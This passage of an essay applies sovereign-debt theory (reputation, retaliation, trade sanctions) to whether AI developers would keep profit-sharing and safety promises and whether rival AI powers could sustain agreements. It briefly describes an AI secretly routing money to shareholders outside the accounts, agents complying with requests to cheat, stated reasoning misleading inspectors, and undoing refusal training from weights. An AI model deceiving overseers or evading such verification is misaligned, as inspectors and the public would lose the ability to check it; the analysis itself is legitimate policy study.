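Bulow and Rogoff's argument also needed insurance, because savings alone would not be enough if the country could not predict its harvests. Suppose that each harvest is good or bad with equal probability, and that lenders pay the country 10 after a bad harvest and collect 10 after a good one. After a good harvest, the country refuses to pay and instead spends 9.09 on a policy that pays 20 if the next harvest fails. That price is fair when interest is 10%. If the next harvest is good, the country renews the policy for 9.09, which is less than the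 10 it used to pay. If the harvest fails, it collects 20, spends 9.09 on the next policy and has 10.91 left, which is more than the 10 it used to receive. The insurer has no reason to care about the earlier default, because it receives the premium before it owes anything.

Bulow and Rogoff concluded that lending to countries must rest on sanctions that creditors can impose directly, not that countries never repay. They built a separate model of how debtors and creditors bargain under the threat of such sanctions.

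### Two ways round the theorem

The theorem assumes that banks and insurers keep their promises to the defaulter. Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe examined this assumption: in *The role of institutions in reputation models of sovereign debt*, they compared bankers who always honour their contracts with governments to bankers who can default on them. If bankers can default, a government's savings are only as safe as its relationship with the people who hold them, and it gets a lasting benefit from staying on good terms. (Kletzer and Wright later built a theory of repeated dealings in which neither side can commit itself.)

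In 1998 the same two economists made a broader reply, that reputation can carry over from one relationship to another. A government deals with employers, investors and other governments as well as with lenders, and none of them can be sure it is the kind that keeps its word. A default is evidence that it isn't. The government can replace its lenders with a savings account, but it may have no substitute for the other relationships.

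In the example, defaulting and saving makes the country better off by 1 a year. If the default also ended an agreement with foreign investors worth 2 a year to the country, it would do better to repay. But this holds only if the second relationship stays valuable for as long as the country could enjoy the gains from default, and if the people on the other side see the default as evidence of how the country will treat them. An investor might conclude that a government that cheats foreign bondholders will also cheat foreign factory owners, or might consider the two largely unrelated.

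Hellwig and Lorenzoni's *Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt* (2009) looked instead at the interest rate. In the formula above, the yearly gain from default disappears if r is zero. If the country's income and debt limit both grow at a rate g, the gain in the year of default becomes (r − g)D\* / (1 + r), which is positive only if interest exceeds growth. Suppose a country owes 100, pays 2% interest and grows by 3% a year. After a year it owes 102, but lenders will now let it owe 103. It can borrow 103, repay the 102 and keep 1. Such a country never has to make a net payment, so it has nothing to gain by defaulting. If interest were 5%, it would have to find 2 from its own income, and Bulow and Rogoff's argument would apply again.

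Hellwig and Lorenzoni found that borrowers can sustain some debt when interest rates are low enough, even if they could still save after defaulting. They also proved that such debt can support the same outcomes as a rational bubble, an asset that people value only because they expect others to value it later.

This reply gives little reason to expect a developer to share part of its profits as promised. The country repays because new loans always cover the old ones, whereas a developer that shares a windfall hands over money it doesn't get back. A reputation that carries over to other dealings is more likely to make a developer keep its promise, provided that the developer still needs someone's trust.

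### What happened to governments that defaulted

Nineteenth-century lenders behaved much as Eaton and Gersovitz assumed. Michael Tomz's *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), a history of three centuries of sovereign lending, includes a study of 16 governments that defaulted between 1820 and 1870. Tomz and Wright report that, of these, only Greece managed to borrow while in default. Greece had stopped paying in 1826 and could borrow in 1833 only because England, France and Russia guaranteed the loan.

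Tomz argued that investors consider the circumstances of a default as well as the default itself. They try to distinguish between governments that pay in good times and bad, those that pay only in good times, and those that may refuse even when they can afford to pay. A default during a slump may therefore do less damage than one during a boom. Tomz and Wright cite supporting research that found governments returned to the market faster after excusable defaults.

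Modern defaulters can usually find someone to lend to them. Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025), in *Beyond Market Exclusion*, used confidential World Bank records of all 54,881 loans and bonds from private foreign creditors to public borrowers in 120 developing and emerging economies between 1970 and 2020. They counted a country as back in the market once its debt to any single creditor rose. On that measure, the median exclusion lasted nine months, and 61% of defaulters had borrowed again within a year. More than three quarters did so before settling with their existing creditors.

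Earlier researchers had found much longer exclusions, partly because they counted a country as shut out unless its total debt to private creditors rose. Ecuador defaulted in 1999, and on the older measure it had no access to credit until 2005. Loan records show that it kept borrowing throughout, but it repaid more on old loans than it received in new ones. The older method gives a median exclusion of 36 months across the full set of defaults. Graf von Luckner and Horn found that, in the standard models, exclusions as short as the ones they measured cannot support the debts that countries actually have.

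New credit still fell by 53% on average after a default and took more than a decade to recover fully. More than half of a country's private foreign creditors never lent to it again, and much of the new money came from lenders that specialise in troubled governments. The comparison accounts for fixed differences between countries and for global shocks, but it cannot rule out that a domestic crisis caused both the default and the fall in lending.

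The price of defaulting also seems to depend on how much creditors lose. Cruces and Trebesch (2011), in *Sovereign Defaults*, estimated creditors' losses in 180 debt restructurings by 68 countries between 1970 and 2010, by comparing the present value of the new debt with that of the old. The average loss was 37%, but half were below 23% or above 53%. Most previous studies had treated all defaults alike, regardless of the size of the loss, and had found that defaulters later paid at most half a percentage point more in interest.

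Cruces and Trebesch then compared the size of each loss with the interest the country paid afterwards, measured as the spread over US government bonds. A loss of 40% was associated with a spread 2.7 percentage points higher in the first year and about 1.3 points higher in the fourth and fifth. Countries regained some access to credit an average of 2.3 years after restructuring if their creditors had lost less than 30%, and 6.1 years after if their creditors had lost more.

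These penalties are substantial, but they may be smaller than the gain from defaulting. Suppose a country owes $10 billion and its creditors lose 40%, which saves it $4 billion. If it then borrows $10 billion and pays an interest rate 2.7 percentage points higher for seven years, the extra interest comes to $1.9 billion. This calculation leaves out the harm from borrowing less, which could be larger. It also assumes that the default caused the higher rate, which Cruces and Trebesch are careful not to claim. A country in worse trouble may impose larger losses on its creditors and also look riskier to lenders afterwards.

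In *At Least Four Theories for Sovereign Default*, Eberhardt compared four explanations for which countries default: reputation, punishment, domestic politics, and spillovers from defaults in other countries. In developing and emerging economies from 1970 to 2015, reputation and spillovers mattered most. The evidence for punishment and politics was less convincing. This ranking held when Eberhardt allowed for capital controls and debt relief or split the sample by period and political regime.

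This is evidence for reputation in a broad sense, but it does not show that governments pay because they fear losing credit. The study's spillovers are the effects of one country's default on another's decision, which are not the spillovers Cole and Kehoe had in mind. *Review essay*, Gill's discussion of three books on default, gives an example from the 1930s. France defaulted on its war debts to the United States in 1932 and suffered few financial consequences, which helped Britain decide to stop paying too. AI developers can learn from each other in the same way. If one drops a costly promise and loses few customers or staff, the others will revise their estimates of L.

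Gill also points out that some policymakers have seemed unconcerned about their reputation with lenders, and that governments have sometimes repudiated debts while acknowledging the cost. So reputation is probably part of why states repay, but the evidence is too mixed to rely on reputation alone.

### A developer that can pay its own way

Few governments in default have the money to do what Bulow and Rogoff's borrower does, so a developer with enormous profits would fit the theorem better than most countries do.

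Suppose a developer spends $150 billion a year on chips, data centres and research. If it earns $20 billion before these costs, it has to raise the other $130 billion from outsiders, and it couldn't keep spending at that rate if they stopped trusting it. If it earns $200 billion, it can cover these costs itself and have $50 billion left. Access to finance is then worth almost nothing to it, so V(good standing) and V(exclusion) are nearly equal. If it also had nothing else to lose, the condition for keeping its promise would reduce to u(y − d) ≥ u(y), which is false for any positive payment d.

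Even while a developer still needs finance, investors may not punish it for breaking a promise to the public. Bondholders have good reason to worry when a government cheats other bondholders, but investors may be pleased when a developer keeps money it had promised to the public, since they get some of it. SoftBank, for example, insisted on the restructuring that removed OpenAI's profit cap.

Customers are a better candidate for enforcing the promise, because the profits they can take away grow with the firm. A developer that withholds a promised 10% of its profits loses money overall if, for as long as it withholds them, it also loses customers who provide more than 10% of its profits. This holds whether its profits are $20 billion or $2 trillion. Of the cases so far, this is the only one in which L could grow as fast as s.

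But customers would have to leave, and most of them would have lost nothing themselves. Lenders in that position have often been willing to deal with countries that defaulted. Graf von Luckner and Horn found that 45% of defaulting countries borrowed within a year from a creditor to which they owed nothing at the time. A company that buys AI services will probably care more about price, reliability and the safety of its own data than about whether a public fund has received its money. If the developer's models are far better than anyone else's, leaving would also be expensive.

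Staff may care more, and some of the Anthropic employees who have pledged their own shares to charity might resign if the company never gave away the shares in its Public Benefit Fund. Their departure would hurt the company as long as they were hard to replace. But if Anthropic succeeds in using AI to improve AI, it will depend less on any particular group of researchers.

Governments rely on developers' promises about security, access and military use, so they have reason to notice whether a developer keeps its word. But a government might not mind a developer breaking a promise to send money abroad if the money stayed in the country and was taxed there.

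Other laboratories would care most about promises to limit or slow development, because a laboratory that restrains itself wants to know that its rivals are doing the same. If a developer broke such a promise, its rivals might stop restraining themselves too. This comes close to the second relationship that Cole and Kehoe's argument needs, but a developer with a large and lasting lead would have little to lose, because its rivals would be too far behind for their restraint to matter.

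The problem is worse because, as Tomz argues, people judge a broken promise by its circumstances. When OpenAI removed its cap and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, each could cite competitive pressure, and people who found this plausible had less reason to think badly of the company. A developer that refused to share $2 trillion of profits would have no such excuse. People would learn a great deal about its character from the refusal, but by then it would need their good opinion much less.

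Reputation can protect a windfall promise only if the developer still depends on people who care whether it pays. The theory doesn't rule this out, and a firm that sells to millions of customers may never be as self-sufficient as the borrower in the theorem. But someone who relies on the promise should be able to say who those people are and what they could take away from the developer.

### Breaches that come to light too late

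The threat of losing its reputation might deter a developer from safety breaches more than from refusing to share profits, because a safety breach could harm customers, employees and governments. A company that has built its business on a developer's models, for example, has a direct interest in whether the developer tested them properly. But a breach can't damage the developer's reputation until people find out about it, which may take years.

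Suppose that skipping a safety measure saves a developer $5 billion a year, but that it would lose business worth $20 billion when people found out. The developer discounts the future at 10% a year. If people find out after three years, it saves $13.7 billion and loses $15.0 billion in present value, so it does better to comply. If they find out after four years, it saves $17.4 billion and loses $13.7 billion, so it does better to skip the measure.

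The calculation assumes that the developer needs its customers as much at the end as at the start. If its growing power halves the cost of being discovered to $10 billion within two years, the developer would profit from stopping payments even if discovery took only two years, because it would save $9.5 billion and lose $8.3 billion.

Small breaches are even harder to punish. Gill describes how Germany paid France slightly less in reparations than it owed each year during the 1920s, but never fell short by enough to provoke a serious dispute. A developer could similarly shorten a test or interpret a threshold in its own favor, and an outsider who noticed might decide that it wasn't worth a quarrel.

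People who do notice a change also have to judge whether it was justified. Eaton and Gersovitz saw the same problem in lending. They argued that lenders should be willing to postpone repayment when a country has had bad luck, but only if they can tell bad luck from mismanagement. Otherwise every borrower will claim bad luck. A developer that relaxes a safety limit will likewise say the limit was pointless, whether or not it believes this.

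Checking this is expensive for any single lender, so Eaton and Gersovitz wanted the International Monetary Fund to monitor borrowers more closely and publish as much of what it found as possible. Outside evaluators could do the same for AI developers if they had access to training and testing as they happened and were free to publish their findings. In the example above, an evaluator who took two years to establish that a developer had skipped the measure would be too late if the developer's dependence on its customers was falling that quickly. If the evaluator could do it within a year, the developer would still lose more by cheating than it gained.

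## Repeated dealings between parties that can still retaliate

The victim of a broken promise can sometimes retaliate without anyone's help. An unpaid supplier can stop delivering, and a state whose rival exceeds an agreed arms limit can build more weapons of its own. Unlike a loss of reputation, this penalty works even if outsiders never hear about the breach or don't care. But the victim must have something to withhold or some way to do harm. Patell and Guest point out that states hold one another to account through repeated dealings. A state with a large enough lead in AI might no longer be constrained by that system, leaving the others with no later chance to punish it.

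### When cooperation pays

Suppose two parties deal with each other every year. While both keep their word, each is better off by b a year than it would be without the relationship. Either can cheat and gain g once, after which the other stops cooperating for good. The cheater then loses b next year and in every year after that. If δ is the weight it gives to next year relative to this one, those losses are worth δb + δ²b + δ³b and so on, which adds up to δb/(1 − δ). Each party therefore keeps its word as long as

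g ≤ δb/(1 − δ)

With δ = 0.9, b = 10 and g = 30, cheating gains 30 and loses 90, so cooperation lasts without anyone enforcing it. But the relationship must be likely to continue. If there is a 20% chance each year that it will end for some other reason, the effective weight on next year falls from 0.9 to 0.72. Cheating then loses only 25.7, less than the 30 it gains, so it becomes the better choice.

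A breach might also leave the victim unable to retaliate. Suppose this happens with probability q, and that the cheater then wins a prize worth D on top of everything that continued cooperation would have brought. Otherwise the cheater loses the relationship as before. The condition becomes

g + qD ≤ (1 − q)δb/(1 − δ)

The table uses the same numbers as before and a prize of 1,000.

| Chance that cheating is decisive (q) | Expected gain (g + qD) | Expected loss | Does cooperation last? |
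|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 90 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 80 | 85.5 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 130 | 81 | No |
| 0.2 | 230 | 72 | No |

Cooperation fails once q exceeds about 5.5%. Without the prize for a decisive breach, it would survive until q reached two thirds, so the threshold is low mainly because the prize is so large.

Patience does less to deter cheating when the prize is permanent, because a more patient party cares more about the prize as well as about losing the relationship. At δ = 0.9, a prize of 1,000 is equivalent to about 111 a year from next year onwards. When q is 0.2, a party that cheats has a one in five chance of gaining 111 a year and a four in five chance of losing 10 a year, so it cheats however patient it is.

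*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, describes what could happen if the stakes rise from one round to the next. Most parties will be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later. As the stakes rise, they expect fewer further rounds, because one party may soon be able to eliminate the others. A commenter replied that early cooperation might let the parties arrange for many small decisions to settle the outcome instead of a few large ones. That would keep q low, but they would have to do it before anyone was close to a decisive lead.

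### Lenders who can cheat too

In Bulow and Rogoff's theorem, a country that defaults on its lenders can still deal with banks and insurers that always keep their promises. Kletzer and Wright's *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* (working paper 1995, journal version 2000) drops the assumption that anyone's promises are reliable. In their model, a country with uncertain harvests trades with one or more lenders, and no one can store the harvest or force anyone else to pay. Each side pays only when the payments it expects to receive later are worth more to it than what it gives up now.

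The country in the earlier example has an income that alternates between 120 and 80, and it borrows 10 in each bad year. (Kletzer and Wright's harvests are random, but alternating ones are easier to follow.) If the lender also gives next year a weight of 0.9, it needs at least 11.1 back on each loan. The country gains as long as it repays no more than about 12.1. If they settle on 11.5, the lender lends because it expects 11.5 next year, and the country repays because it will want another loan the year after.

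The lender's threat never to lend again after a default may not hold, because carrying it out would hurt both sides and they could agree to drop it. Kletzer and Wright therefore looked for a punishment that the lender would want to carry out. Their lender stops lending until the country makes a payment that gives the lender the whole benefit of starting again. In the example, the country would have to pay 12.1 in some later good year before it could borrow, and 12.1 on every loan after that. The lender prefers 12.1 to 11.5, so it has no reason to forgive the default. Defaulting would leave the country no better off than if it had no lender, so it repays in the first place.

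A second lender might offer the country better terms during the moratorium. But when the second loan falls due, the original lender can offer the country a fresh start in return for a payment slightly smaller than the country owes the second lender. The country cannot bind itself to refuse, so the second lender expects to lose its money and does not lend. Kletzer and Wright call this cheating a cheater, and cite evidence that the Maghribi traders of the late medieval period did the same.

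Bulow and Rogoff's insurer has a similar problem. It charges the country 9.09 for a policy that pays 20 if the harvest fails. At that price it expects no profit from later policies, so when the harvest fails it gains more by keeping the 20 than by keeping the customer. A country that foresees this won't buy the policy.

The history of sovereign lending fits this account fairly well. Kletzer and Wright cite economic historians who found that governments usually paid far less than their contracts required, yet lending to them was very profitable on average. Governments and their lenders usually continued to deal with each other after a default. Reputation or sanctions could also explain these facts, so they do not show that the outcomes were due to this mechanism.

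Unlike the country in the model, a developer can store what it earns, in cash or in its own data centres, so it will keep paying a partner only while the partner supplies something it can't replace. Suppose it owes a government $200 billion a year, and the government provides electricity, land and permits in return. If the developer stops paying, it keeps $200 billion this year but loses what the government provides, minus the payment, in every later year. With δ at 0.9, it pays only if what the government provides is worth at least $222 billion a year to it. The people meant to receive a windfall have nothing comparable to withhold unless a government acts for them.

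### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Retaliation is easier to arrange while the parties are still roughly equal, which is also when they gain most from an agreement. In Forethought's example, each great power values every tenfold increase in resources equally. A 50% chance of 10,000 units and a 50% chance of 1 is therefore worth the same to each power as 100 guaranteed units, because 10,000 is four tenfold increases from 1, and the average outcome is two. An even split would give each power 5,000 units.

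The benefit shrinks as one side becomes more likely to win. The next table shows the smallest guaranteed amount each side would accept instead of the gamble, and how much of the 10,000 units is left for them to divide.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite would accept | Least the other would accept | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
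| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

An even split suits both sides as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. Above that, the favourite insists on more than half, and at a 99% chance it insists on at least 91%. Once it is certain to win, it has nothing to gain from a deal.

The weaker side has reason to make a deal early rather than wait for its odds to improve. Forethought shows that waiting reduces the expected surplus from any starting odds, provided that both sides learn the same things and interpret them in the same way. Suppose the stronger side has an 80% chance of winning, which leaves a surplus of 8,409 units. If new information is equally likely to move that chance to 65% or 95%, the surplus will become either 9,577 or 3,688, an average of 6,632. The stronger side may still want to hold out for better terms, but the weaker side can offer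 those terms now, using the surplus that they would expect to lose by waiting.

This depends on how the parties feel about risk. If they cared about each unit equally, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than an even split, and neither would have any reason to sign. Two governments that fear subjugation probably prefer a guaranteed half to an even chance of everything.

The same caution would also make a deal harder to break. Suppose a power that tries to seize everything and fails is left with 1 unit because the other side retaliates. On Forethought's scale, it would abandon an even split only if it was more than 92% sure of success, while a power that cared about each unit equally would do so at about 50%. So a deal between cautious powers could survive even if they were quite unequal, as long as the weaker one could still inflict a devastating loss and the stronger one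 wasn't nearly certain of success.

### Growing in step

Forethought proposes balanced growth as a way to preserve the ability to retaliate. The powers agree to expand in proportion to each other, and if one grows too fast, the other retaliates before the gap becomes large. Each side then faces many small temptations to break the agreement instead of one enormous one. This works only if each side can see what the other is capable of, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation.

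The Cold War arms treaties provide a partial precedent. The SALT and START agreements relied on satellites and on-site inspections to reveal cheating. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences because a state with strong defences could attack without fearing the response. By remaining vulnerable, each side kept q low. Rival AI powers could similarly leave each other a way to disable their most advanced systems. Forethought cites a proposal of this kind by Hendrycks and colleagues, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

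However, AI capabilities are harder to verify than missile silos. Forethought worries that one power might secretly assemble the technology for a breakout, and that the other would discover the breach too late to respond. Rapid progress makes such delays more dangerous. If two powers start level, one doubles its capabilities every year while the other stands still, and inspectors take a year to confirm the breach, the first could be twice as strong as the second by the time the second reacts. Forethought also considers limiting deals to certain resources or renegotiating them periodically.

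### AI systems that carry out the penalties

Even with balanced growth, a cheater may count on the victim backing down, because punishing a breach after it has happened may be costly and achieve little. Forethought suggests that each power could hand the decision to an AI system designed to retaliate anyway. The Soviet Union is thought to have built a cruder version, often called Dead Hand, to launch nuclear weapons after an attack. An AI system could match its response to the size of the breach. A power could also install a system to damage its own assets if it broke the deal, which would raise L directly.

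The Center on Long-Term Risk post notes that outsiders can trust a simple mechanism because they can see how it works, but that a simple mechanism can't represent a complicated agreement. Unforeseen details such as unusual weather can also make it misfire, and have nearly caused accidental nuclear launches. A system that could interpret a complicated agreement would make fewer such errors but would be much harder to inspect.

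Patell and Guest discuss weapons that fire only in response to aggression, an idea they take from Eric Drexler, and AI systems that refuse to help attack another country, even when their own government asks. A rival would have to believe that every AI system it knew about would refuse and that no others existed. To check for others, it might have to track large amounts of computing power inside the other country. Inspectors would have to repeat their checks, because anyone with a model's weights can easily undo the training that makes it refuse. The guarantee would also have to cover each successor, because a system that refuses to help with an attack could otherwise help build one that doesn't. But if nobody could change an AI system's goals, nobody could correct a mistake in them, which Patell and Guest regard as a serious risk in itself.

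In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose a more flexible arrangement, in which AI agents carry out a government's instructions unless doing so would breach a treaty the government has signed. Before acting, an agent looks for provisions that might apply, interprets them, consults the rulings of any designated tribunal, and estimates the chance of a breach. If that chance is too high, it refuses. The proposed uses include upholding promises to share the benefits of AI.

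A leader who wants to break a promise usually needs the help of officials, who may refuse or talk to the press. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. As AI takes over more of the officials' work, governments and firms lose some of the internal resistance that helps keep them honest. The proposed treaty-following agents might restore it.

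An agent may still not apply a treaty reliably. At a leading international law competition for students in 2025, judges unknowingly scored some submissions written by AI. They rated these average to superior but found the legal analysis weak. In experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, models correctly described how to identify customary international law but did not follow that method to reach their own answers. An inspector who read an agent's stated reasoning could therefore be misled about how it decides. Models have improved since then, but better legal knowledge would not by itself make their stated reasoning reflect more accurately how they decide, or prove that a government was running the model it had shown to inspectors.

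### An enforcer that both sides build

Two powers could build an enforcer together instead of inspecting each other's systems. Forethought imagines an impartial military, run by AI and strong enough to deter either of them from breaking the deal. *Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative post, argues that rival states have always lacked such an enforcer. People can sign contracts because a state can enforce them, and the American states created a federal government with authority over them, but no global body has ever been trustworthy enough for great powers to give it their weapons. AI might be, if there were strong guarantees that it would follow fixed rules.

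Any enforcer that can defeat both powers is worth capturing. Forethought thinks joint design could make an AI enforcer resistant to tampering and easy to verify, which is optimistic given how hard it is to verify today's models. *Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges that one side might sabotage the system during training, and that every method of checking it would need checking too. It replies that the parties need only enough verification to make the deal better than the alternative, which is fair when the alternative is war but weaker when one side believes it is about to win anyway.

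The Center on Long-Term Risk post discusses a less powerful body that would judge whether the parties intend to keep their promises but wouldn't punish anyone. It would need much more computing power than any of the parties, and would have to keep growing as they did. The resources this requires could outweigh what the parties gain from being able to trust each other.

Even if an enforcer could perfectly uphold a deal between two powers, the deal would not protect anyone outside it. *Freeing Thucydides* warns that if AI systems were loyal to political leaders personally, the leaders of the major powers could divide everything among themselves and make the arrangement permanent.

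### Joint development

Another way to stop a breach from being decisive is to make sure that neither side has a secret lead. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out that copying a finished model costs almost nothing. If the United States and China shared every new model, neither could get far ahead, but either could keep its best model back and share an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging a leading laboratory from each country, for instance OpenAI and DeepSeek, and giving the merged laboratory enough money and chips to remain the best in the world. Each country would receive its own version of the same base model. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running models roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

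A country that wanted to cheat would then have to outdo the joint laboratory in secret, without the researchers and chips it had contributed. This is much harder than withholding a model, so q would be lower. The division of computing power is less secure, because chips inside a country's borders remain under its control. Each country could also use what its researchers had learned to start a separate project.

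Governments do not seem close to accepting any of this. Chatham House judges enforceable agreements politically untenable for both the United States and China at present. The United States sees no reason to constrain its industry through treaties, and China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress described plans for AI talks between the two governments, but also a report that the talks would not take place. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was due to lead the American side, said that month that a pause was impossible because China would not pause.

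### Whether firms could use the same devices

*Law-Following AI 3*, by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, considers two leading AI firms that agree to split their profits and observe common safety standards so that neither has to race. Each has reason to doubt that the other will comply. One firm's AI could set up a separate agent that secretly earned money and sent cheques directly to the firm's shareholders. Because the money would never appear in the firm's accounts, the other firm would have trouble claiming its share. The AI could also corrupt the legal process if the dispute went to court.

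O'Keefe suggests that both firms agree to use only advanced agents that obey the law, and instruct those agents to treat the agreement as binding on them. A neutral inspector, sworn to confidentiality, would check the agents and how the firms developed them. If the firms ended up in court, neither could use an AI system that the other did not have. O'Keefe does not expect these safeguards to be perfect. He also sets aside competition law, which could be a large obstacle. Authorities routinely treat agreements between rivals to share profits or restrict output as cartels, so the firms would probably need a government's permission.

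Unlike great powers, firms already have a government above them that could require inspections and protect trade secrets, so they would not have to create an enforcer. This advantage lasts only while the government remains stronger than the firms. If they outgrew it, they would be like two great powers without armies. They could retaliate only by ending cooperation, competing harder or cutting off technology, which a firm about to win everything could tolerate.

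Forethought's argument for signing early is also weaker for firms. A shareholder who owns stock in two competing companies doesn't much mind which one wins, so gains little from an agreement to split the proceeds. Founders and employees with most of their wealth in one company have more reason to want such an agreement as insurance against losing. Shareholders who own both stocks would also have reason to sign if racing destroyed value, for instance by causing accidents.

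Safety promises between rival laboratories fit this mechanism better than promises to the public, because each laboratory can answer a breach by dropping its own restraint. Suppose, using the numbers from the start of the section but in billions, that restraint is worth $10 billion a year to each laboratory and that one could gain $30 billion by secretly breaking the agreement. The agreement holds if neither laboratory expects a breach to give it an unbeatable lead. It fails if they think a breach has even a 10% chance of winning them a further $1 trillion. The laboratories would have to keep that chance small by limiting the size of each advance and letting inspectors see it before it was complete.

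Joint development would remove the rivalry, but it would make promises to everyone else harder to enforce. Two competing developers can each lose customers, staff and government contracts to the other. If they merged, anyone who wanted to punish the new firm for keeping a windfall it had promised to share would have fewer competitors to turn to.

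## Sanctions on trade, chips and market access

Most people who might receive part of an AI windfall have no way to retaliate if the money never comes. Bondholders often can't retaliate directly against a country that defaults either, and they have looked to courts and governments at home to obstruct its trade. The country can use savings instead of loans, but savings do not give it access to foreign ports. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, argued that the threat to trade is the main reason countries repay. A country that repudiates its debts has to ship goods by roundabout routes to avoid seizure, and it loses the short-term credit that importers and exporters rely on. Peruvian officials estimated that getting around such sanctions would cost 10% to 15% of the value of their country's trade.

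### Bargaining over the trade at risk

Bulow and Rogoff pointed out that lenders and a debtor country would bargain over repayment, whereas earlier economists had usually assumed that lenders could collect as much as the country would lose by repudiating its debt. Sanctions hurt the debtor a great deal and bring the lenders little, so both can gain from a settlement that avoids them. In the model, the two sides take turns making offers while the country's exports wait in port. The lenders can bind themselves by contract to leave the trade alone, but the country cannot bind itself not to ask for better terms next year, so in effect they bargain every year over that year's trade.

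Let V be what a year's exports are worth abroad. The most that lenders can collect in that year is the smaller of the debt due and

V × min[f, 1 − h, a/(a + e)]

Here f is the fraction of V that the country would lose by trading under sanctions, and h is what the goods are worth at home, as a fraction of their value abroad. The rates a and e measure how quickly the country and the lenders lose from delay, either because they are impatient or because the goods are rotting. The country won't pay more than it would lose under sanctions, or more than it gains by selling the goods abroad instead of consuming them. It also won't pay more than the lenders can bargain for, which depends on which side loses less by waiting.

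Suppose the country that owes 11 in a good year exports goods that are worth 40 abroad but 24 at home, and that delay costs both sides equally. If sanctions would cut its trade by 15%, the top of the Peruvian estimate, lenders can collect only 6. If they would cut its trade by half, lenders could collect up to 16, so the country pays the full 11.

The developer with profits of $2 trillion owes $200 billion a year. Suppose enforcers can interfere with business worth $300 billion a year to the developer. Both sides lose from delay at the same rate, except where the table gives different rates.

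| Developer's situation | Most that enforcers can collect | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Would lose 10% of this business under sanctions | $30bn | Cost of the sanctions |
| Would lose 40% | $120bn | Cost of the sanctions |
| Would lose 90% | $150bn | Bargaining |
| Would lose 90%; delay costs it 15% a year and enforcers 35% | $90bn | Bargaining |
| Would lose 90%, but could earn 80% as much by using its models itself | $60bn | Its alternative to selling |

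When sanctions would take 90% of the business, the developer stands to lose $270 billion, more than the $200 billion it owes, yet it pays only $150 billion. It pays less because it can keep its products off the market while talks continue, and the enforcers collect nothing until it sells something. Enforcers who could make one final offer would get the full $200 billion, but they would have to convince the developer that they would refuse anything less. So the test used so far, s ≤ L, can overstate what a threat will bring in. Harsher sanctions wouldn't raise the payment, since the developer's share of the bargain no longer depends on them.

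Bulow and Rogoff assumed that the debtor borrowed because it was the less patient side. A very rich developer may be the more patient one, particularly if the enforcer's own hospitals and offices stop working properly without the developer's models. The developer may also have less need to sell. A banana exporter can't do much with unsold bananas, but a developer that can't sell access to a model can still use it for research or to run its own businesses.

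Once a debt exceeds what lenders can collect, adding to it brings them almost nothing. The same is true of promises to share profits. If enforcers can collect at most $150 billion in a year, and 10% of a developer's profits already reaches that limit, promising 20% instead adds nothing of value, at least for that year.

Third parties may pay part of the settlement. When sanctions disrupt trade, the debtor's trading partners also lose, and Bulow and Rogoff argued that banks and debtors could use this to get money from taxpayers in the creditor countries. Similarly, if a government's voters depended on a developer's products, the developer and the people it owed might persuade that government to subsidise a deal, for instance through tax relief.

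In this model nobody imposes sanctions, because both sides know everything relevant and settle at once. The economist Julio Rotemberg built models in which bargaining is costly and sometimes fails. In his models, creditors spend more on proving they are tough when more is at stake, and the sanctions that follow a breakdown are larger when debts are larger. These models seem closer to what would happen in a dispute over $200 billion, where a developer might reasonably doubt that a government would carry out its threat.

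### Trade after a default

The best-known evidence that defaulters lose trade comes from Andrew Rose's *One Reason Countries Pay Their Debts* (2005). Rose used fifty years of data on trade between pairs of more than 150 countries, and took the dates of debt renegotiations from the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments. He compared actual trade with the predictions of a gravity model, which estimates how much two countries trade from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. After a renegotiation, trade between a debtor and its creditors was about 8% a year lower than the model predicted, for around 15 years.

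That is a long time, but income falls by less than trade because the goods a country can no longer export still have some value at home. Suppose the country in the example trades 40 a year, all with its creditors, and loses 8% of that trade, or 3.2 a year. If the goods are worth 60% as much at home, its income falls by only 1.3 a year. Over 15 years, at 10% interest, the present value of that loss is 9.7, a little less than the 11 the country keeps by defaulting.

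It is also doubtful that creditors cause the fall. If they did, a defaulter's trade with them should fall by more than its trade with other countries. Martinez and Sandleris (2011), in *Is it punishment?*, found that it does not. They also found little evidence of wider punishment by major creditors acting together. In a survey of the research, *The Costs of Sovereign Default*, Sandleris (2016) reports that a defaulter's total trade falls by about 3.2% a year in the first five years after default, allowing for the state of its economy, and considers sanctions an unlikely cause. Private firms in the country also find it harder to borrow abroad, which could reduce trade without anyone intending to punish the country. Direct investment is a partial exception, because some evidence suggests that the fall is mainly in investment from creditor countries.

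The threat of sanctions may be strong even though evidence of sanctions is weak. On Bulow and Rogoff's account, a threat that works produces a settlement, so researchers will see few sanctions. Corazon Aquino, then president of the Philippines, said the threat of losing trade credit had forced the government to sign an agreement with its creditors. But leaders who have made an unpopular payment have a reason to say they had no choice.

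Creditors' governments once used harsher methods. Between 1870 and 1913, foreign powers sometimes responded to a default by sending gunboats or taking control of the country's finances, for example by collecting its customs duties and passing the money to bondholders. Kris Mitchener and Marc Weidenmier, who studied defaults in this period, called these measures supersanctions. After a supersanction, the estimated probability that a country would default on new bonds fell by more than 60%, and countries spent about half as long in default. Bulow and Rogoff list American interventions connected with debt in Venezuela, the Dominican Republic, Haiti, Honduras and Nicaragua between 1902 and 1930.

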